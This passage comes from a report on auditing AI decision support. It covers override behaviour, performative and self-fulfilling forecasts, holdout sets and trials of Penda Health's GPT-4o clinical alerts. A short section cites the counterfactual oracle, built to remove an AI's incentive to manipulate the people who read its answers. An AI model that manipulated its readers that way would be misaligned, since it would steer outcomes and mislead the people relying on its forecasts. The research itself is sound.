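| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |

Participants overrode the complementary algorithm more often and made better decisions with it. If they had followed it every time, they would have been right in only about 72% of cases, judging by the applicant data that McLaughlin and Spiess report. A company that chose between the algorithms by accuracy alone, or by how often people followed them, would have picked the one that led to worse decisions.

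The game was unusually favourable to this approach because the designers knew exactly what the participants could see. In practice, designers would have to find out where people go wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest studying the decisions people make without the AI, and recommending a different action only where they make enough mistakes. Records from silent mode are useful for this, although selective labels can hide some of the mistakes. Designers could also try several algorithms at random and, for each type of case, keep the one that leads to the best outcomes. This works only if people would respond to a recommendation in the same way whichever algorithm it came from.

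### When people follow advice to avoid blame

People may follow advice they think is wrong because a mistake would have worse consequences for them if they had overridden the AI. For example, a judge who releases someone against the algorithm's recommendation may face a public outcry if that person commits a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this as an extra penalty for errors made by going against the advice.

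Suppose wrongly releasing someone does three times as much harm as wrongly detaining someone. A judge who weighs only these harms should release anyone whose risk of offending is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and the judge expects a personal penalty twice as bad as a wrongful detention if a release goes wrong. The threshold falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%. The judge would then detain someone with a 20% risk, despite believing that release would be better for everyone else.

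In the ledger, this would look like successful advice because adherence would rise. But the judge would be making less use of information the algorithm lacked, such as what the defendant said in court. To detect this, judges could record a provisional decision and their own risk estimate before seeing the advice, at least in a sample of cases. If they often switch to detention afterward without changing their risk estimate, avoiding blame is a likely explanation.

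McLaughlin and Spiess show that the algorithm should recommend the cautious option less often if people are afraid to override it. It can also give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, which leaves judges to decide borderline cases themselves. But even an uncertain prediction may contain useful information, which the judges would then lose. An organisation could measure whether withholding the advice improves outcomes by showing it in a random half of borderline cases and comparing the two groups.

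## When advice changes the outcome it predicts

Outcome performativity occurs when a prediction or piece of advice changes the outcome it is about. For example, a forecast that a patient will get worse can lead doctors to prevent the decline, whereas a forecast of rain doesn't affect the weather. This effect can make a useful warning look wrong in a ledger, or a harmful forecast look right.

Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, describe it with the function

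p*(x, ŷ)

An outcome is performative if issuing a different prediction ŷ would change its probability for a case with the same characteristics x. In ordinary forecasting, the probability depends only on x.

A prediction can change an outcome by changing the action the ledger records, as when a warning leads a doctor to prescribe a drug. It can also have a direct effect that bypasses the recorded action, as when a patient hears a grim prognosis and stops eating. Only the direct effect violates the ledger's assumption that advice works through the recorded action alone.

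Kim and Perdomo's setting, outcome performativity, is a special case of performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In the general framework, using a model can change both the cases and their outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of patients who exaggerate their symptoms because they know a high risk score brings extra care. Outcome performativity excludes such changes to the cases, since x stays the same whatever the prediction.

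It also leaves out how advice in one case affects other cases. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the example of car navigation, where a driver's travel time depends on the routes recommended to other drivers. Investment advice can have the same problem if enough people follow it to move the price.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the general framework doesn't consider what would happen if nobody used a model. A ledger based on that framework therefore couldn't compare a human using AI with a human alone.

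### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose an AI flags patients who have a 40% risk of getting worse without treatment and a 10% risk with it. Staff treat 80% of flagged patients, whatever their risk, and would treat none of them without the flag. Of every 100 flagged patients, the number who get worse is

80 × 10% + 20 × 40% = 8 + 8 = 16

In Kim and Perdomo's notation, p* is 16% with the flag and 40% without it, so the flags spare 24 patients in every 100. But someone who only compares flags with outcomes will see 84 false alarms and a 40% forecast that looks far too high.

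The AI's flags seem less accurate when staff treat more of the flagged patients. If staff treated all of them, only 10 in 100 would get worse. If they grew tired of the apparent false alarms and treated only half, 25 in 100 would get worse, and the flags would seem more accurate.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond with fluids and a steroid, and the blood pressure holds, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Clinicians may then stop trusting a model that was helping their patients.

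Recording the action solves much of the problem. In the example, 8 of the 20 untreated patients got worse, which matches the forecast of 40% without treatment. So did 8 of the 80 treated patients, which matches a forecast of 10% with treatment. This is another reason for a ledger to record separate forecasts for the advised action and the alternative. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that make such forecasts, which they call "prediction under intervention".

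This simple check works only because staff chose whom to treat without regard to risk. If they had treated the sickest patients first, fewer than 40% of the untreated would have got worse, and the forecast would still look too high. The analyst would then have to adjust for confounding differences between treated and untreated patients.

### Forecasts that cause what they predict

Balcarcel and colleagues also give an example of a forecast that confirms itself. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies.

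The ledger would score this as a success, because the doctors followed the advice to withhold ECMO and the patient died as predicted. The last column, which estimates the result of following the advice, would copy the actual outcome. After several years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model on its own records, and the predicted chance of survival falls from 9% to 0%. The analyst can't correct this by comparing similar patients, because none of them got ECMO.

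A patient who dies after doctors withhold ECMO because of a poor prognosis might have died on ECMO too. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prediction "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it only changes how the outcome comes about. The record is the same in both cases, so doctors can't learn from it whether they were right to withhold treatment.

A harmful model can even become more accurate by the usual measures. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that has always given radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. But fast-growing tumours, which shorten life, respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. With invented figures for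 six-month survival, the result might be:

| Tumour | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy | Model's forecast from old records | Under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% (treated) |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% (not treated) |

The new rule causes 20 extra deaths among every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours. If the two types of tumour are equally common, the model's score for ranking survivors above non-survivors rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The score improves because the new rule has widened the gap in survival between the two tumour types.

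A higher score after deployment doesn't always mean harm. If the centre had previously treated nobody, giving patients with slow-growing tumours a treatment that helped them would also widen the gap. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting with two groups of patients, what a change in the score means depends on who got treatment before and whether the new rule favours patients with good or bad forecasts.

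They also prove that a model whose forecasts match outcomes both before and after deployment can't have improved any treatment decisions in this setting. Either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where that made no difference. A hospital that requires accuracy to stay stable after deployment may therefore reject a model because it improved treatment.

If the forecasts correctly describe results under the old practice, and nothing else has changed, the gap between forecast and outcome is the effect of the new practice. That effect would be 24 fewer patients getting worse in the flag example and 20 more deaths in the radiotherapy example. But other things usually change too, such as staff, patients and treatments. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model.

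### When people learn from the advice

Advice can also change how people decide without it. Doctors who see the same warning many times may learn to spot the problem themselves, or they may come to rely on the AI and lose the skill. Clinicians at Penda Health, for example, triggered fewer first alerts as they used its AI system. In either case, the decisions doctors make alone differ from those they made before the AI arrived.

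Here are two invented hospitals, with the number of patients per 100 who do badly:

| | Human-alone before the AI | Human-alone a year later | Human-with-AI a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors learn | 20 | 17 | 16 |
| Doctors lose skill | 20 | 24 | 16 |

At the hospital where doctors learn from the advice, a trial that started after a year and withheld advice at random would find that showing it spares only one patient in every 100. Compared with the records from before the AI, four more patients in every 100 are spared. If nothing else has changed, three of those four are spared because of what the doctors have learned. The hospital might reasonably stop paying for the AI, but the benefit could fade as those doctors leave.

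If doctors lose skill by relying on the AI, the same trial would find that showing the advice spares eight patients in every 100, but half of that benefit only makes up for the doctors' worsened judgement. The trial correctly shows what would happen if the hospital hid the advice tomorrow, but not what introducing the AI has achieved.

Perdomo and colleagues' framework assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of cases and outcomes. This excludes changes that happen as people learn, when the same flag on the same kind of patient can lead to a different result.

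People affected by a decision can learn too. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company whose model rejects job applicants and tells them how to improve their chances. It might suggest a master's degree in software engineering or more activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree teaches applicants something, but they can use software to fake GitHub activity. If many do, the company's next model will learn to ignore it, and applicants who followed that advice may be rejected again. A ledger that tested the advice only against the old model would have scored it as good.

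To track these changes, an organisation needs records from before the AI arrived and, ideally, some sites that don't use it yet. If doctors' results without advice change at the hospitals with the AI but not at the others, learning or loss of skill is a likely explanation. Withholding advice in some cases at every hospital can't show this, because all the doctors have been exposed to the AI.

### Retraining on results the model has changed

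Developers often retrain a model when its forecasts stop matching outcomes. If the model caused the mismatch, retraining can make things worse.

In the flag example, suppose the system flags any patient with a forecast above 20%. After deployment, 16% of flagged patients get worse, so a model retrained on these records forecasts a 16% risk for similar patients and stops flagging them. Staff stop treating them, and their risk returns to 40%. After the next retraining, the model flags them again, and the cycle repeats.

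Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions and small changes to the model change outcomes only slightly. A threshold can violate the last condition. Here, moving a forecast from 19% to 21% changes the treatment of 80% of the patients.

Even when retraining settles on a stable model, that model isn't necessarily good. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) describe a patient in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. If the model forecasts 30% and doctors treat half of such patients, the average risk is exactly 30%, so the forecast looks perfect and retraining doesn't change it. But half the patients miss a treatment that would cut their risk by 40 percentage points. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) likewise warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the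 models retraining settles on can be far from the best available.

Long before machine learning, economists worried about forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people would react to them. The Lucas critique in macroeconomics concerns a related problem. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, however people react, as long as the forecast affects only the outcome and the outcome stays within a fixed range. But these forecasts can still be as inaccurate as any available.

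Suppose savers' reactions to a forecast make their bank fail with exactly the forecast probability. A forecast of 50% would be right on average but wouldn't help anyone tell whether the bank will fail. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would both be perfectly accurate, but the first would save the bank and the second would destroy it. Kim and Perdomo distinguish between "forecasting" an outcome and "steering" it, and accuracy measures only the forecasting.

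### Assigning predictions at random

Comparing flagged patients with unflagged ones can't show whether flags change outcomes, because a good model flags the patients who are more likely to do badly anyway. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes randomly assigning each case a prediction of 0 or 1 with equal probability. If outcomes then differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain, the predictions must have affected them.

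Let α₀ be the share of cases with the outcome after a prediction of 0, and α₁ the share after a prediction of 1. Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = χ² × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] ÷ [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where χ² is 3.841, the usual threshold for statistical significance in a chi-squared test of two groups. For outcome rates of 20% and 25%, this gives

N = 3.841 × (0.9 − 0.2025) ÷ 0.005 ≈ 536

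The formula omits statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. It finds the group size at which the expected result just reaches significance, so a trial of that size would miss the effect about half the time. Replacing 3.841 with 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting it and roughly doubles the number of cases.

| Outcome rates | Cases per group by the formula | Cases per group for 80% power |
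|---|---|---|
| 16% and 40% | 27 | 55 |
| 20% and 25% | 536 | 1,095 |
| 20% and 21% | 12,520 | 25,600 |

A single hospital can therefore detect large effects easily, but may not be able to detect small ones. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that using a model may be inappropriate if an organisation can't make or justify enough random predictions to detect a subtle effect and has no other way to look for it. That seems too strict for an effect of one percentage point on a minor outcome, but reasonable if the outcome is death.

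Random predictions are hard to justify in medicine, since nobody should tell doctors at random that a patient is dying. Randomised display is safer because the AI's forecast is real and only whether staff see it is random. The table's first row applies to the flag example, where 16% of patients get worse if staff see the flag and 40% if they don't.

A trial can find no difference even if predictions harm some patients, because benefits to others can cancel out the harm. It can also miss effects that appear only after it ends.

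Gower-Winter and Krempl tested their method on data from the fashion website ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items on the page at random. They treated an item's position, left or right, as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. Because a position on a web page is not really a forecast, the study mostly shows how much data it takes to detect a tiny effect.

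### Scoring forecasts that nobody saw

A forecast can't change an outcome if nobody sees it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, build on this with a design called the counterfactual oracle, an AI that answers questions and earns a reward only for answers that people never read. Chance hides a small share of its answers, and an automatic system later compares them with what happened. The reward is

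R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, F is the true result, o is the AI's answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when the AI gives its honest expectation. One such score is −(F − o)². The AI does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's main aim was to remove the AI's incentive to manipulate its readers, but the same rule can keep a ledger's scores free of the forecast's own influence.

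They tested the idea with 26 imaginary companies whose profits depended partly on published forecasts. If people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6 without any forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 gives

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

The AI's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. If someone had scored the published forecasts instead, the best answer would have been 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The correct forecast is 6 if nobody sees it and 10.5 if everyone does.

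In medicine, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which a random group of patients, called a holdout set, receives care that doesn't use the risk score. Developers use these patients' results to update the score. Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If developers retrained the score on women who had taken aspirin because of it, the new score could seriously underestimate the risk. Retraining only on women who got a score but no aspirin wouldn't solve this, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

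The harm falls on the people whose forecasts stay hidden. In the flag example, hiding 100 flags would lead to about 24 more patients getting worse. This would give only a rough estimate of the untreated risk, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 50%. Hiding 400 flags would halve the width of the interval but quadruple the harm.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a holdout set can still be the more ethical choice, because without one, a biased score may harm everyone. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the total loss can grow in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N people. A population 1,000 times as large would have only 100 times the total loss. The case for a holdout set is therefore stronger in a national screening programme than in a small clinic.

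*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests the easier alternative of giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced. This avoids hiding anything, but it leaves less data to learn from. It could also introduce confounding, because patients whom doctors treat despite a bleak forecast may differ from the rest.

Hidden forecasts show how well the AI predicts what happens without its advice, but not whether seeing the advice helps. Measuring that requires comparing outcomes in cases where the advice was hidden with outcomes in cases where it was visible. A hidden forecast about a treatment also can't be checked if nobody gives the treatment. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking their oracle whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

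Even when a forecast is hidden, the outcome may not be what it would have been without the AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question while the first one's answer is hidden, because the second answer could change the outcome.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when a forecast warns of danger, users want it to prove wrong because people acted on it. A ledger should therefore score a warning's accuracy on cases where the warning was hidden from users, and its usefulness by comparing outcomes in those cases with outcomes where users saw it.

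### Comparing whole policies

A ledger usually estimates what would have happened if people had followed the advice in one case and everything before it had stayed the same. The estimate can mislead if each decision affects later cases.

Suppose a hospital treats 100 infections a month with either a broad antibiotic, which kills many kinds of bacteria, or a narrow one. Using the broad drug one month makes bacteria more resistant the next. The number of treatments that fail is:

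| Drug used last month | Broad drug this month | Narrow drug this month |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 20 | 25 |
| Narrow | 8 | 10 |

The hospital has always used the broad drug, although an AI recommends the narrow one every month. A ledger that evaluates each month separately estimates that following the advice would have led to 25 failures a month instead of 20, so the advice looks worse every month. Over a year, it would estimate 300 failures under the advice, compared with the 240 that occurred. But if the hospital had followed the advice all year, it would have had 25 failures in the first month and 10 in each of the other 11, or 135 in total.

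Machine-learning researchers call the gap between the results of what someone did and the results of an alternative "regret". Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, distinguish the standard measure from one they call policy regret. If x₁ to x_T are the actions taken over T rounds, y is the alternative, and f_t is the loss in round t, then

Standard regret = Σ [f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y)]

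Policy regret = Σ [f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − f_t(y, …, y)]

Standard regret changes only the current action, while policy regret changes every action up to that point. In the antibiotic example, the standard regret for not following the AI is 240 − 300 = −60, which suggests that ignoring the advice prevented 60 failures. The policy regret is 240 − 135 = 105, which shows that ignoring it caused 105. (Arora and colleagues compare the actions taken with the best alternative in a set, but here there is only one.)

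Arora and colleagues point out that standard regret compares what happened with an impossible situation, in which the person takes one set of actions while the world reacts to another. They prove that no method can guarantee low policy regret if past actions can affect losses forever. In their proof, a bad first choice causes the maximum loss in every later round, yet standard regret is zero because every option after that choice is equally bad.

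The problem is manageable if the effects of past actions fade. Arora and colleagues keep to one action for a block of rounds longer than those effects last, and judge it by its average result. If the hospital chose a drug at random each month, the broad drug would average 14 failures and the narrow one 17.5, so the broad drug would wrongly look better. If it chose at random every six months instead, the averages would be 19 for the broad drug and about 11 for the narrow one.

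Longer blocks mean fewer comparisons, so it takes longer to get an answer. If the effects last for years, the hospital may need to compare itself with others that follow a different policy from the start. Even that comparison could fail if resistant bacteria spread between the hospitals.

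## What audits of medical advice have found

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, has come closest to keeping a shadow ledger. It recorded what its AI system advised, what clinicians did and how some patients fared, including when clinicians could not see the advice. The records lack one part of such a ledger, an estimate of what following the advice would have produced. The closest substitute is a review of 12 safety reports, in which reviewers judged whether an alert could have prevented the harm.

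Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. The AI system, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. Each time a clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the system returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice the clinician can choose to open, and red means a pop-up appears about a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge the pop-up but can ignore its recommendation.

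### Visible and hidden alerts

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without access to AI Consult at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda gave access to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic and ran the system in silent mode for the rest. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives 20,859 visits with access where the paper gives 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits.

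Penda's main measure was the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, where the AI's last check of at least one section was still red. The system also ran silently for clinicians who never saw an alert, so Penda could calculate this share for them too.

| Share of visits | With access, at the start | With access, at the end | Without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check of any section red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% throughout |
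| Last check of any section red | 35–40% | 20% | about 40% |

In the first month, access to the software made little difference to how many visits ended in red. According to OpenAI, clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not realise how important the alerts were. The software was also slow, so some alerts came after the clinician had already explained the plan to the patient. Penda sped the system up, had respected colleagues coach the others, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended in red fell to 20% only after these changes.

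The fall in first-check alerts suggests that clinicians learned from the advice and made fewer of the choices that set off an alert. Without the silent group, Penda couldn't have ruled out other explanations, such as a seasonal change in illnesses.

To check whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had access. The table shows their results for the main period, from March onwards.

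| Type of error | Relative reduction with access (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 |
| Ordering tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 |

Based on these figures, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Whether a visit contained an error is partly a matter of opinion. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement like this would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

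A more serious concern is that the physicians saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with access wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. Some of the improvement may therefore be in what clinicians wrote down rather than what they did, especially for history-taking, where the reduction was largest.

Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit. Of those whose clinicians had access, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour can be a misleading guide to the quality of care. Those who got inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who got only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had received the treatment they wanted.

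OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it, and all but one of the paper's authors worked for either OpenAI or Penda.

### Grading clinicians by the AI's own opinion

The rate of unresolved red alerts is a circular measure, because the same AI generates the advice and classifies whether the clinician has dealt with the problem. It counts clinicians as failing when they rightly reject a bad alert and as succeeding when they follow harmful advice. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

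Korom and colleagues tested the measure by comparing the AI's final colour with the physicians' ratings. The table shows how often the physicians found an error in each part of the visit.

| Part of the visit | AI's last check red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

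The colours helped identify errors in diagnosis and treatment. But the physicians found no treatment error in almost a third of the visits where the AI's last check of the treatment was red, and they found one in a third of those where it was green. For tests, the colours didn't help identify errors. A clinic that judged its staff by red alerts about tests would only be rewarding them for agreeing with the AI.

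Another problem is that Penda uses the measure to coach and rank clinicians, and the quickest way to clear an alert may be to add a sentence to the notes, whether or not the patient's care changes. Access halved the share of visits that ended in red, but the physicians found only 13% fewer treatment errors.

AI graders also found a larger reduction in errors than the physicians did. When Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models rate the visits, GPT-4.1 found 21.5% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with access, and o3 found 19.1% fewer. The team acknowledges that this may reflect Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it, because clinicians with access had spent weeks editing their notes until a similar model stopped flagging problems. The models' ratings matched physicians' ratings more often than physicians' ratings matched each other, so the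 models may also be more consistent graders.

A ledger can still use the AI's colours to find cases worth reviewing. But the clinician's action should be judged by reviewers who don't know what the AI recommended, or by the patient's outcome.

### The 12 safety reports

Any Penda staff member can file a safety report when a patient is harmed or narrowly avoids harm. Staff filed 12 during the study, and reviewers compared each with the AI's log.

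| Reviewers' finding | Clinician without access | Clinician with access |
|---|---|---|
| An alert might have prevented or reduced the harm | 3 | 3 |
| The AI failed to suggest a safer course | 0 | 3 |
| The notes were too limited, or the patient left too early, for the AI to help | 2 | 1 |

In the group without access, hidden red alerts concerned a failure to investigate anaemia, an unsafe prescription for a newborn, and a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The young adult died. The AI had logged several red alerts calling for a closer heart and lung examination, but the clinician could not see them.

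The other death was of an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access to the AI. The AI produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them. The ledger therefore doesn't show whether the clinician overrode the alerts or the alerts never appeared.

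The AI was no help in three cases. In one, the clinician misdiagnosed a child's peptic ulcer. In another, a woman got a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In the third, the clinician missed a positive test for a stomach infection. The reviewers found no case where the AI's advice had created a new danger.

These reports are limited evidence that following the alerts would have prevented harm. About 40% of visits without access ended with a red alert, so about two in five such visits would be expected to have one even if the alerts were unrelated to harm. Three out of five is only slightly higher. The chest pain case is better evidence because its alerts concerned the organs that needed examining, but nobody knows whether a closer examination would have saved the patient. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, which makes a warning look more decisive than it would have among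 the day's other alerts.

Staff filed seven reports with access to the AI and five without it. This difference does not suggest that the AI did harm, because the numbers are tiny and depend on what staff noticed and chose to report.

### Whether anyone must act on a hidden warning

The chest pain case raises the question of whether an organisation running an AI in silent mode has a duty to tell someone when the AI logs a warning that a patient may be in danger.

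One argument against such a duty is that the organisation is running the warnings silently because it doesn't yet know whether they are any good. Acting on them would expose patients to untested advice and spoil the comparison. It would also be a lot of work. If 40% of the 18,990 visits without access ended in red, a doctor would have had about 7,600 to review, or nearly 100 a day, and would have spent most of the time on minor or imaginary problems.

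The first argument weakens as evidence accumulates. During the first month, Penda reviewed the red alerts that clinicians with access were ignoring, found them generally of high quality, and started a campaign to get those clinicians to pay attention. After that, it was harder to argue that the same alerts were too uncertain to show to anyone else. But good alerts don't necessarily lead to better outcomes, and Penda had no evidence yet that these did.

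Penda read the log only after someone reported harm, which is too late for the patient concerned. A reasonable compromise is to decide before the silent period begins which few warnings are too serious to hide. A warning about an infant with low oxygen would qualify, unlike one about a missing detail in the history. The serious warnings could go to a senior clinician on call, who would decide whether to intervene. The ledger should mark these cases, because they no longer show what happens without the AI.

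An organisation can avoid the question of whether to act on hidden warnings by switching the AI off for the comparison group, as Penda did in a later trial. This doesn't make patients safer, because a young adult with dangerous chest pain is in the same danger whether or not the AI logs a warning that nobody acts on. It also leaves no record of what the AI would have advised.

### A trial with patients' outcomes

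*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports the later trial, which ran at all 16 of Penda's clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have access to AI Consult and 51 to have no access, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Experts who did not know which group a patient was in decided what counted as treatment failure.

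Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the AI, but after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, they were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two results can point in opposite directions because the groups had different mixes of clinics. The trial randomised officers, not patients, and some clinics ended up with far more patients in one group than the other. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with the AI and 401 without, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 with and 585 without.

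| Treatment failures | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk clinic | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Low-risk clinic | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

Patients do better with the AI at each clinic but worse with it overall, because three-quarters of the patients with the AI are at the high-risk clinic. The failure rate would be 1.9% if everyone at both clinics had the AI and 2.5% if nobody did. A few busy officers with unusually sick patients can skew the raw total in a similar way.

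The adjusted result is the better guide because it compares similar groups. In Agweyu and colleagues' analysis of individual clinics, the estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16. But the trial didn't show a benefit. Its adjusted estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

News reports of the trial gave different impressions depending on which result they chose. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Michigan Public, 2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. An audit should report both the adjusted and raw figures, and the people running it should choose the adjustment method before they see either.

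The trial may have understated what the AI could do. Penda offered no extra incentives to follow the advice this time, and in the earlier study access made much less difference before coaching began. The trial also started four days after that study ended, at the same clinics and with a new random assignment, so some of the officers without access had very probably used the AI before and may have kept what they learned from it.

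### A thousand red alerts

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their choice justified in only 28.4% of cases. Even if all 232 complete refusals were unjustified, clinicians had followed at least some of the advice in the other 484 unjustified cases. A ledger that recorded only "followed" or "overridden" would have missed most of what the panel objected to.

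In the trial, patients whose clinicians could see the advice did not clearly do better than those whose clinicians could not, although the review, taken alone, suggests that patients were losing a great deal because clinicians ignored good advice. That loss could be real, since the trial didn't test what would have happened if clinicians had followed every alert, but the panel gave an opinion about it, not a measurement.

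One explanation is that most mistakes in primary care don't have serious consequences within two weeks. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without access, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many of these patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

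If failures fell by the same 13% as treatment errors, they would drop from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17.5. The trial's results are consistent with a drop of that size. Detecting it would take roughly 140,000 patients, using the trial planners' allowance for similarities between patients seen by the same officer. Bilal Mateen, who worked on the trial, gave NPR a figure of about 139,000 in a story that Michigan Public republished. The planners had hoped to detect a halving of failures, from 20 per 1,000 to 10, which in hindsight was far too optimistic.

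Another explanation is that advice can be safe and appropriate without being very useful. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the recommendations were helpful about half the time and that the rest were rarely wrong. Njeri also described a four-month-old with what looked like a cold, whose heart defect would have gone unnoticed without a yellow alert. One such case could matter more than hundreds of correct reminders, but it might not show up in a 14-day count of treatment failures.

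Following the advice more often isn't always better, either. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu et al., 2026) examined 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version that clinicians had to ask for advice. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. In 118 records, the final notes fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first draft.

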